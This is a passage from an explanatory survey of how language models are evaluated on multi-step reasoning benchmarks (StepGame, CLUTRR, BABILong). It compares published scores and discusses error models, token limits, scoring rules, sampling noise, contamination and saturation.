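The list of extracted relations removes only StepGame's varied wording, yet it lowered every model's mean score, so the wording is not what makes long stories hard for these models. Extraction mistakes caused some of the drop, but they were few. The extracted relations matched the true ones with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and invented facts) of about 95%.

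The grid helps because the program has already added the steps, so the model only has to find two letters and compare their rows and columns. The work is split much as it is in the solver systems, and scores likewise hardly fall as k grows. At k = 1, GPT-5.1 scores 92% with the grid and 99% with the text, because the conversion introduces errors into questions the model could almost always answer from the text.

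Written reasoning mattered more than model size. The Qwen3 models ran in reasoning mode, and Qwen3-8B averaged 59.2% on text, well ahead of LLaMA3.1-70B, which has about nine times as many parameters. Qwen3-14B averaged 67.8%, no worse than Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues' search prompt raised LLaMA3.1-70B from 44.7% to 78.8% and GPT-5.1 from 74.3% to 86.0%, but Qwen3-32B only from 67.0% to 68.0%.

The experimenters ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to "none", which switches off the long hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models can do before they answer. GPT-5.1 would probably score higher with that reasoning on, and developers have since released stronger models. The 58% at k = 10 is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what current systems can do.

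### Small models trained on compass questions

Andreakis and colleagues trained eleven versions of their one-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for a phone, on different parts of the compass questions. These questions need only one step. On StepGame, the eleven versions scored between 12.7% and 14.9%, and the model without this training scored 14.2%.

Always giving the most common answer would score between 12.5% and 14.6%, depending on k, as calculated in the section on StepGame. So there is no sign that any of the twelve models could do the task, and the training on compass questions did not carry over.

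Another version was trained on a composition table, which lists two-step combinations such as "x is south of y, and y is east of z". It scored 18.4% on StepGame. Training on these combinations seems to have helped a little, but Andreakis and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the gain could be luck.

The reverse transfer also failed. After training on StepGame questions with one or two hops, the model got 14.4% on the compass questions, where guessing gives 12.5%.

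These figures don't show that a model of this size cannot learn StepGame. An even smaller model reached 98.8% with the adapters of Yang, Huang and colleagues, after training on worked StepGame solutions. The test also didn't let the model write out its steps. The testing program computed the probability the model assigned to each possible answer and took the most probable one, which makes a ten-link chain much harder to solve.

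### CLUTRR from the stories alone

*PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models on CLUTRR without training them on it. It pooled the original benchmark's six test sets, which include stories with every kind of distractor, into 3,977 items. Each model got one attempt at each item, and the prompt contained one solved example.

Models that answered without long reasoning scored between 22.5% and 35.0%, apart from Mistral's coding model Codestral, which scored 3.7%. The reasoning models scored around 50%, with Alibaba's QwQ-32B at 52.1% and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at 47.7%. Qwen3-32B gives the cleanest comparison, scoring 51.6% with its reasoning mode on and 22.5% with it off. With nearly 4,000 items, the standard error is under one point, so sampling noise does not explain that gap.

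Codestral scored 3.7%, below the 5.6% expected from guessing at random among the permitted answers, so it probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept.

Naik and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at three levels of reasoning effort and with different limits on how many tokens (pieces of words) it could write. If the model reached the limit while still reasoning, it returned no answer and the item counted as wrong.

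| Reasoning effort | Token limit | Accuracy | Unanswered items | Accuracy on answered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8,192 | 52.5% | 148 | 54.5% |
| High | 8,192 | 45.6% | 990 | 60.8% |
| High | 16,384 | 50.6% | 621 | 60.0% |

At the lower limit of 8,192 tokens, high effort scored seven points below medium effort. At a limit of 32,768 tokens, high effort reached 53.1%, slightly above medium effort's score at 8,192. The order of the two settings depends on the token limit, which many papers report only in an appendix.

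The last column overstates the model's accuracy, because the unanswered items are probably harder than average. When the limit doubled, the model answered 369 more items and the number of correct answers rose by about 199. That is 54% of the additional items, compared with 61% of those it had finished within the lower limit.

Naik and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because the stories contain distractors and the models had neither training on the task nor an explicit graph of the family. Faults in the stories probably also lower the scores, since even Yang and colleagues' solver system lost many points on the original release. If the six test sets share those faults, 52% is closer to the highest score achievable in practice than it looks.

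Stronger models do better, at least on other selections of CLUTRR stories. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scores given earlier are still well below the 100% that trained human annotators reached on clean stories.

### Small errors that add up, or no combining at all

Accuracy may fall with k for two reasons. A model may be able to combine facts but make occasional mistakes, so longer chains give it more chances to make one. Or it may be unable to combine facts at all, and score lower on long stories because fewer of their questions can be answered without combining them.

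If a model gets each link right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten links in a row right with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. It should do better on StepGame, because a question at k = 10 spans only four links on average. Averaging 0.97ᵈ over all possible distances d gives 89%. GPT-5.1's 58% on text and the other models' scores are well below both figures.

The model that cannot combine facts also makes a definite prediction. In a story with k sentences, a share of 2/(k + 1) of all pairs of letters appear together in one sentence. Suppose a model answers questions about those pairs with accuracy a and guesses among the nine labels otherwise. Its accuracy is

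a · 2/(k + 1) + (1/9) · (k − 1)/(k + 1).

The value of a is the accuracy at k = 1, so no other number has to be fitted. The predictions in the table come from these formulas, not the papers. The 83% and 95% were chosen to fit the curves below them.

| | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted: looks up one sentence or guesses, a = 100% | 100 | 70 | 56 | 41 | 33 | 27 |
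| GPT-4, answer only | 100 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Predicted: looks up one sentence or guesses, a = 93% | 93 | 66 | 52 | 38 | 32 | 26 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B, text | 93 | 62 | 50 | 36 | 32 | 27 |
| Predicted: 83% per link on the route | 83 | 78 | 74 | 66 | 60 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B, text | 94 | 78 | 72 | 65 | 63 | 50 |
| Predicted: 95% per sentence in the story | 95 | 90 | 86 | 77 | 70 | 60 |
| GPT-5.1, text | 99 | 92 | 85 | 79 | 62 | 58 |

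GPT-4 and LLaMA3.1-70B both match the prediction closely, with LLaMA3.1-70B staying within five points of it at every k from 2 to 10. Both models' scores look like those of a system that finds the sentence naming both letters, if there is one, and otherwise guesses. For these two models, under these prompts, an inability to combine facts explains the decline better than small errors do.

However, GPT-4 averaged 79% from k = 3 to k = 10 when it wrote out its steps, a score it could not have reached by looking up single sentences. It could combine several relations, but not when it had to answer immediately.

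Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, does combine facts. Its scores from k = 2 to k = 10 are within four points of what a constant 83% success rate per link would give. But that rate is much lower than 97%, and it does not fit the model's 94% score at k = 1. Evidently a single link is easier when the story has only one sentence than when it has several.

No constant success rate per link fits GPT-5.1's scores, because the rate would have to fall from 94% at k = 2 to 86% at k = 10. A constant rate of 95% per sentence in the story, whether or not the question needs the sentence, fits better up to k = 6. Beyond that, the model mostly does worse than predicted, by 13 points at k = 9. This pattern suggests that the errors come from handling the whole story, including deciding which sentences matter, which agrees with Li and colleagues' view that finding the chain is the hard part.

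The comparison is weakened because all these curves slope downwards, and different mechanisms can produce similar slopes. The comparison also assumes that the test items follow Shi and colleagues' description, with two random letters per question. A better test would sort the answers by the number of links between the two letters instead of by k. A model that only looks up sentences would score near 100% at one link and near chance at two or more, however long the story. If a model makes small errors, its accuracy would decline gradually with the number of links.

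CLUTRR scores are easier to interpret because each question spans the whole chain of facts. A model that handles each fact correctly 95% of the time would score 88% on stories of two or three facts and 63% on stories of eight to ten. GPT-5.4 scored 89% and 60% in Chen and Ma's tests, so a small error rate per fact is enough to explain its decline. Some of the errors may come from mistakes in the stories themselves, because longer stories contain more separately written pieces.

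### Why two published scores rarely compare

GPT-4 with Li and colleagues' search prompt averaged 90% from k = 3 to k = 10. GPT-5.1 with the same method averaged 83% in the 2026 study, and at k = 10 it scored 70% where GPT-4 had scored 95%. These scores don't show that GPT-5.1 is worse at the task, because the two tests used different settings and different items, 20 per k for GPT-4 and 125 per k for GPT-5.1. At k = 10, GPT-4's confidence interval extends down to 76%, which covers most of the gap.

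Sample size affects scores even within one paper. In the 2026 study, Qwen3-32B averaged 67.0% on text across 5,000 items in the main experiment and 63.6% across the 1,000 items used to test a method for switching between text and grid. GPT-5.1 averaged 74.3% on 1,250 items and 71.2% on 500.

A model that reads every sentence correctly would score only about 90% on the original StepGame items, because some of the labels are wrong. A score of 85% on the original version may therefore reflect better reasoning than 90% on the corrected version.

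Descriptions of the distractors can also be hard to interpret. The 2026 study describes StepGame as having distractors and cites the corrected version, but it treats the number of letters in a story as fixed by k, with a median of six. That fits clean stories, which have k + 1 letters, but not noisy ones, which have more. Comparing its scores with GPT-3's from 2023, which came from the noise set, would mean comparing two different tests.

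CLUTRR evaluations differ in which answers they permit, and this is easy to overlook. Sinha and colleagues' networks chose among 22 kinship terms, while Naik and colleagues' prompt allowed 18, which did not include "brother-in-law" or "sister-in-law". The shorter list makes guessing slightly easier. More importantly, it rules out the other reasonable answer in the story of Charles and Randolph, which favours the benchmark's label.

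Averages can also weight the test sets differently. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, report that Llama-3.1-8B averages 25.5% over the CLUTRR test sets. Naik and colleagues instead pooled all the items, which gives the larger sets more influence. The models, and probably the prompts, also differ, so a reader can learn little about either model by comparing Llama's 25.5% with the 35.0% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

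Letting a model write out its reasoning has the largest effect on its score. It raised Qwen3-32B's score by 29 points on CLUTRR and GPT-4's by about 42 on the longer StepGame items. Whether a test allowed written reasoning, and with what token limit, are therefore the first details to check. Some tests, such as those by Andreakis and colleagues, use a program that compares the probabilities of fixed answers. Their scores belong with the answer-only results, regardless of how well the model could do with room to reason.

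### Whether the models had seen the items before

StepGame, CLUTRR and the programs that generate them are public. Shi and colleagues' code repository contains the full list of templates, and Li and colleagues have published their corrected data and code. Any of this could be in a model's training text. Helff and colleagues warn that benchmark items and paraphrases of them increasingly overlap with training data, so what looks like reasoning may be memorization.

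A model that had memorised many test items should keep a fair share of its accuracy on long chains, because the remembered label is one word however long the story is. At k = 10, LLaMA3.1-70B scored 27%, one point above the score predicted for a model that looks up single sentences and guesses the rest. With 500 items the standard error is two points, so remembered answers can have added little to the score. CLUTRR's stories have been public since 2019, and the open reasoning models in Naik and colleagues' test still got about half of them wrong.

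This argument covers only whole items with their answers. A model might have learned the templates from the public code and so read StepGame's sentences unusually well. GPT-4's 100% at k = 1 is compatible with that, though any strong model should be able to read one such sentence. A model might also have learned CLUTRR's list of kinship rules. Neither would produce a suspiciously high score on long chains, but either would make a benchmark score a poor guide to performance on ordinary prose.

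Naik and colleagues avoid this problem by generating new puzzles for their own benchmark. A model sees strings before and after a series of replacements and has to find the replacements and their order. GPT-5 solved 94% of the puzzles with ten replacements in one attempt. With up to four attempts per puzzle, it solved 44% of those with 20 replacements, 14% of those with 25 and 5% of those with 30. The decline with length therefore also occurs on new puzzles. It is much steeper than a constant error rate per step would produce, but these puzzles are also harder than StepGame's because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of replacements.

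Pashby's kinship problems are more relevant because they use invented words, which should cause a model that relies on remembered family puzzles to fail. The invented words hardly hurt the performance of models that could write out their reasoning.

Helff and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on generated puzzles about toy trains, in which the model must find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. Its CLUTRR accuracy rose from 25.5% to 32.1%. Leaked CLUTRR stories cannot explain the rise, because the new training data did not involve families. The model might have reasoned better, or it might have answered in the required form more often, since the same training raised the share of well-formed rules on the train puzzles from 80% to 100%.

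Researchers could easily test for memorization directly by generating new StepGame or CLUTRR items with the public programs, matching them to the old ones in k and distractors, and running the same model with the same prompt on both. A higher score on the old items would suggest that the model had memorized them. The new items would still share the old templates, though, so detecting a model that has learned the templates would require test items with unpublished wording.

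## BABILong: bAbI facts placed in long documents

StepGame and CLUTRR make a question harder by adding links to the chain of facts. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) keeps bAbI's questions but spreads the sentences of the bAbI stories through old books, to test language models that could by then accept more than 100,000 tokens at once.

### Hiding a story in a book

The generator starts with a bAbI story, its question and its answer. It adds sentences from a book, in their original order, until the text reaches a chosen length, and inserts the story's sentences at random points between them. The books come from PG-19, a collection of works published before 1919. In the story about Priya, "Priya grabbed the milk" might follow a sentence about a shipwreck, and "Priya travelled to the garden" might come a hundred pages later. The story's sentences stay in order, so the milk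 still ends up in the garden.

The released lengths range from 0K, which is the bAbI story alone, to 10 million tokens. In the tasks Kuratov and colleagues measured, stories average about 120 tokens, or roughly 0.1% of a 128,000-token item.

A reader now has to find the story's sentences among the book's ordinary prose before combining their facts. The combining is the same as in bAbI, where the reader works out who took the milk and where that person went last. bAbI already required some searching as well, because the reader has to ignore Tom's walks.

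### The 2024 results

Kuratov and colleagues tested 34 language models, mainly on bAbI's first five tasks. The table shows the number of sentences in the stories, the accuracy of always giving the same answer, and the models' median accuracy on the stories alone. Both accuracies are percentages.

| Task | Sentences in the story | Supporting facts | Always giving the most common answer | Median accuracy at 0K |
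|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single supporting fact | 2–10 | 1 | 18.7 | 99 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 2–68 | 2 | 18.7 | 64 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 4–320 | 3 | 21.5 | 38 |
| 4. Two-argument relations | 2 | 1 | 17.7 | 55 |
| 5. Three-argument relations | 2–126 | 1 | 18.9 | 80 |

BABILong treated 85% accuracy as satisfactory. On task 1, most models met that standard only up to about 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B up to 16,000, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-2.5-70B up to 64,000. On task 2, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro met it on the stories alone, and no model met it once book text was added. On task 3, every score was below 80%.

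Kuratov and colleagues concluded that popular models effectively use only 10% to 20% of the text they can accept. That describes task 1 well. On tasks 2 and 3, the median model got 36% and 62% of the questions wrong even with no book text added, so length can explain only part of the failure on those tasks.

The BABILong paper also tested retrieval, in which a search program picks the passages most similar to the question and gives the model only those. Retrieval scored about 60% on task 1 at any document length, but below random guessing on tasks 2 and 3. For the question "Where is the milk?", the search finds the sentence in which Priya grabs the milk. It is likely to miss the sentence in which she goes to the garden, because that sentence doesn't mention milk. The search also loses the order of the sentences, so the model can't tell which of a person's moves came last.

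Small networks trained on the task did much better on long texts. The Recurrent Memory Transformer, built on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, reads a text in segments of 512 tokens and carries a small memory from each segment to the next. Kuratov and colleagues trained it on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. It could still answer single-fact questions in texts of 11 million tokens, and a successor reached 50 million.

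### Results by task in 2025

Wu and Song (2025), in *Scaling Context, Not Parameters*, tested MegaBeam, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts 512,000 tokens, on BABILong without training it on the benchmark. At 512,000 tokens, accuracy on single-fact questions was 29%, down from 73% at 64,000 tokens. Accuracy on two-fact questions was 3%, down from 33% at 32,000 tokens, and on three-fact questions it was 18%, down from between 35% and 41% at shorter lengths. Accuracy barely changed between 32,000 and 512,000 tokens on task 4 (47% and 44%) and task 5 (71% and 75%).

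MegaBeam's 3% is too low to be a failure of reasoning alone, because guessing at random among the six possible places would score about 17%. The model must usually have answered with something other than one of those places, perhaps a word from the book or a statement that the text does not mention the milk. Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026), in *Voltic*, report averages between 3% and 7% for networks with 45 million parameters on short BABILong items, which suggests the same problem. Scores this low mostly show whether a model answers in the expected form.

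The steady score on task 4 is also weak evidence of relational reasoning. In the published examples, the two facts name three places and the question names one of them, which leaves two possible answers. A model that finds both facts but cannot tell "north of" from "south of" would score about 50% by guessing. MegaBeam's scores are close to that at every length, and so is the 2024 median of 55%.

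Wu and Song report an average of 35% over the five tasks at 512,000 tokens. That average includes scores of 3% on one task and 75% on another, so it is a poor measure of either skill.

### Separating finding from combining

A wrong answer does not show which step failed. If a model says the milk is in the kitchen, it may have missed the sentence about the garden, or it may have read that sentence but not applied the rule that a carried object moves with its carrier. Asking the same question about the story without the book text shows whether the added length caused the error. It did if the model answers the short version correctly, but not if it fails there too.

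The bare story still contains bAbI's own distractors, up to several hundred in task 3. bAbI labels the supporting facts, so it is easy to make a third version that contains only those facts.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turns such comparisons into a number:

R = (S_full − S_none) / (S_facts − S_none),

where S_full is the score with the whole text, S_none the score with only the question, and S_facts the score with only the necessary passages. R is the share of the possible gain that survives in the long text. In Xia's own generated test, Qwen2.5-14B kept 99.9% of the gain at 4,000 tokens and 16.3% at 32,000, but it kept all of it when a search program supplied the passages. Its difficulty was therefore in locating them. Xia's check on BABILong itself stops at 4,000 tokens and has no version with only the facts.

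Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) provide numbers for a similar calculation on task 3 in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*. They selected the harder questions, in which an object enters the same place more than once. If the football came to the garden first from the bedroom and later from the bathroom, the answer to "Where was the football before the garden?" is "bathroom", but "bedroom" is easy to choose by mistake. They trained models on 4,000 items of at most 8,000 tokens and tested them on items of up to 128,000. Their method, Randomized YaRN, gives the words of a short training text position numbers from a much longer one, so that the model has already trained on large position numbers when it is tested.

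The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is calculated from them, with accuracy on the bare story in place of S_facts and the accuracy of random guessing among six places (16.7%) in place of S_none.

| Model and training | 0K | 8K | 32K | 128K | Share of the gain kept at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training on the task | 20.3 | 21.0 | 23.9 | 18.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4 | 93.1 | 88.9 | 63.0 | 59% |
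| Qwen2.5-7B, Randomized YaRN | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 83.9 | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, Randomized YaRN | 93.1 | 97.4 | 95.1 | 87.5 | 93% |

The first row is almost flat because the model scores close to guessing even on the bare story. Its score has little room to fall, so the row doesn't show that the model tolerates length, and the ratio would be meaningless. The score at 128,000 tokens is informative about the effect of length only after ordinary fine-tuning has taught the same model to combine the facts.

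The cause of a wrong answer can still be unclear, since a model might find all three facts in a long text but fail to connect them because they are far apart. Xia has models cite the passages they used, and the same method could work here. A wrong answer with correct citations would suggest that the model failed to combine the facts.

Longer texts seem to make BABILong test a separate skill. Kuratov and colleagues compared model rankings on BABILong with those on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. The rankings agreed closely at 0K and less as the texts grew, with a correlation of 0.455 at 64,000 tokens. RULER, another long-text benchmark, had a correlation of 0.910 with MMLU at that length.

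### Details that move the scores

The official scorer searches the model's output for the task's possible answers, such as the six places, and ignores any that the question names. The output counts as correct only if the reference answer is the only one left, so an output that lists several places is wrong even if it includes the right one. This rule accepts full sentences such as "The most recent location of Charlie is balcony", the form that most of the prompts' solved examples use. Mehta and colleagues describe the official metric as exact match, which would reject such a sentence unless someone first extracted the place. Two papers that cite the official metric may therefore have scored their outputs by different rules.

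The questions also do not fully match across lengths. For the smaller release, Kuratov and colleagues drew 100 of bAbI's 1,000 test questions at random for each task and length. If they drew separately each time, two lengths share only about ten questions. At an accuracy near 60%, the difference between two separate samples of 100 has a standard error of about seven points, so a ten-point drop from one length to another may be chance. A larger release has 1,000 items per length, but it covers only five tasks and lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

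Even large samples can differ systematically from one length to another. Mehta and colleagues had 305 questions at most lengths, but 304 at 2,000 tokens and 264 at 1,000, probably because the longest stories do not fit (320 sentences take about 2,000 tokens). The 1,000-token set would then lack the longest stories, which are probably the hardest. This could explain why all eleven of their trained systems scored higher at 1,000 tokens than on the bare stories, even though added book text would be expected to make a question harder.

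Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Google's content filter blocked up to 14% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers as the texts grew longer, and Kuratov and colleagues left these items out of their main comparison. A model that gets 80% of its answered items right but refuses 14% would score 69% if refusals counted as errors.

### Whether BABILong is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. AIMS's *BABILong*, an entry in a Stanford University database of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated but gives no task, length, model or criterion for that label. It lists 526,202 items and 83 "subjects", apparently the systems that answered them. In June 2026, Mehta and colleagues wrote that performance on task 3 is not saturated "even among frontier LLMs". They tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters,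 but did not give scores for frontier models or the lengths at which those models fall short.

Both statements can be true, because the label covers the whole benchmark and the remark covers only its hardest common task. The median score on task 1 with only the bare story as input was already 99% in 2024, and small trained networks have since answered it in texts of millions of tokens. Task 3 has stayed harder. In *Q-RAG*, Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues (2025) compared systems, including proprietary models, and found that most did worst on it.

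Neither statement shows how well the frontier models of late 2026 do on task 3. The 2024 scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from models several generations old, and Mehta and colleagues switched off Qwen3's written reasoning, which made a large difference on StepGame and CLUTRR. Current models that reason before answering probably do far better on the bare stories. Finding out whether they also do so at a million tokens would require a test that reports task 3 scores separately for each length.

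Specialised systems have nearly removed the effect of length on task 3. Sorokin and colleagues trained a search program to pick one passage at a time, based on the passages it had already picked and their positions in the text. After picking "Priya grabbed the milk", it can look for Priya's later moves. Its accuracy hardly fell between one and ten million tokens. It trains on bAbI's labels for the supporting facts, so it has the strong supervision that Weston and colleagues treated as an upper bound in 2015.

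### How well the books hide the facts

bAbI's vocabulary of about 150 words carries over, and it gives the story away. "Sandra journeyed to the bathroom" stands out in a Victorian essay, and a short program that kept only sentences with one of a few names and one of a few verbs would recover nearly the whole story. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that trained models can quickly learn which words mark a fact. When they inspected the Recurrent Memory Transformer, its memory stayed almost unchanged through the book text and changed when a fact appeared. Its success at 11 million tokens is therefore mostly evidence that it can filter out a familiar kind of sentence and remember what it kept. It also trained on bAbI's own training stories, so any shortcuts in them remain available.

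The problem is smaller for a model without such training, although the solved examples in the prompt show it what the facts look like. The book text around the facts can also interfere. One sample item hides its facts in a passage about landscape gardening, and the answer is "garden". The released test items reuse bAbI's 2015 test questions, so contamination is possible even with new padding, although Kuratov and colleagues call generated benchmarks immune to it.

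*PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference in style makes the facts artificially easy to find. The paper's own test uses long lists of student records, with questions that ask for one student's details, a comparison of two students or an average grade. Since every record has the same form, a model can't pick out the relevant ones by their style. A similar version of BABILong could pad each story with generated sentences about other people and objects, which would keep bAbI's questions and remove the contrast with the prose.
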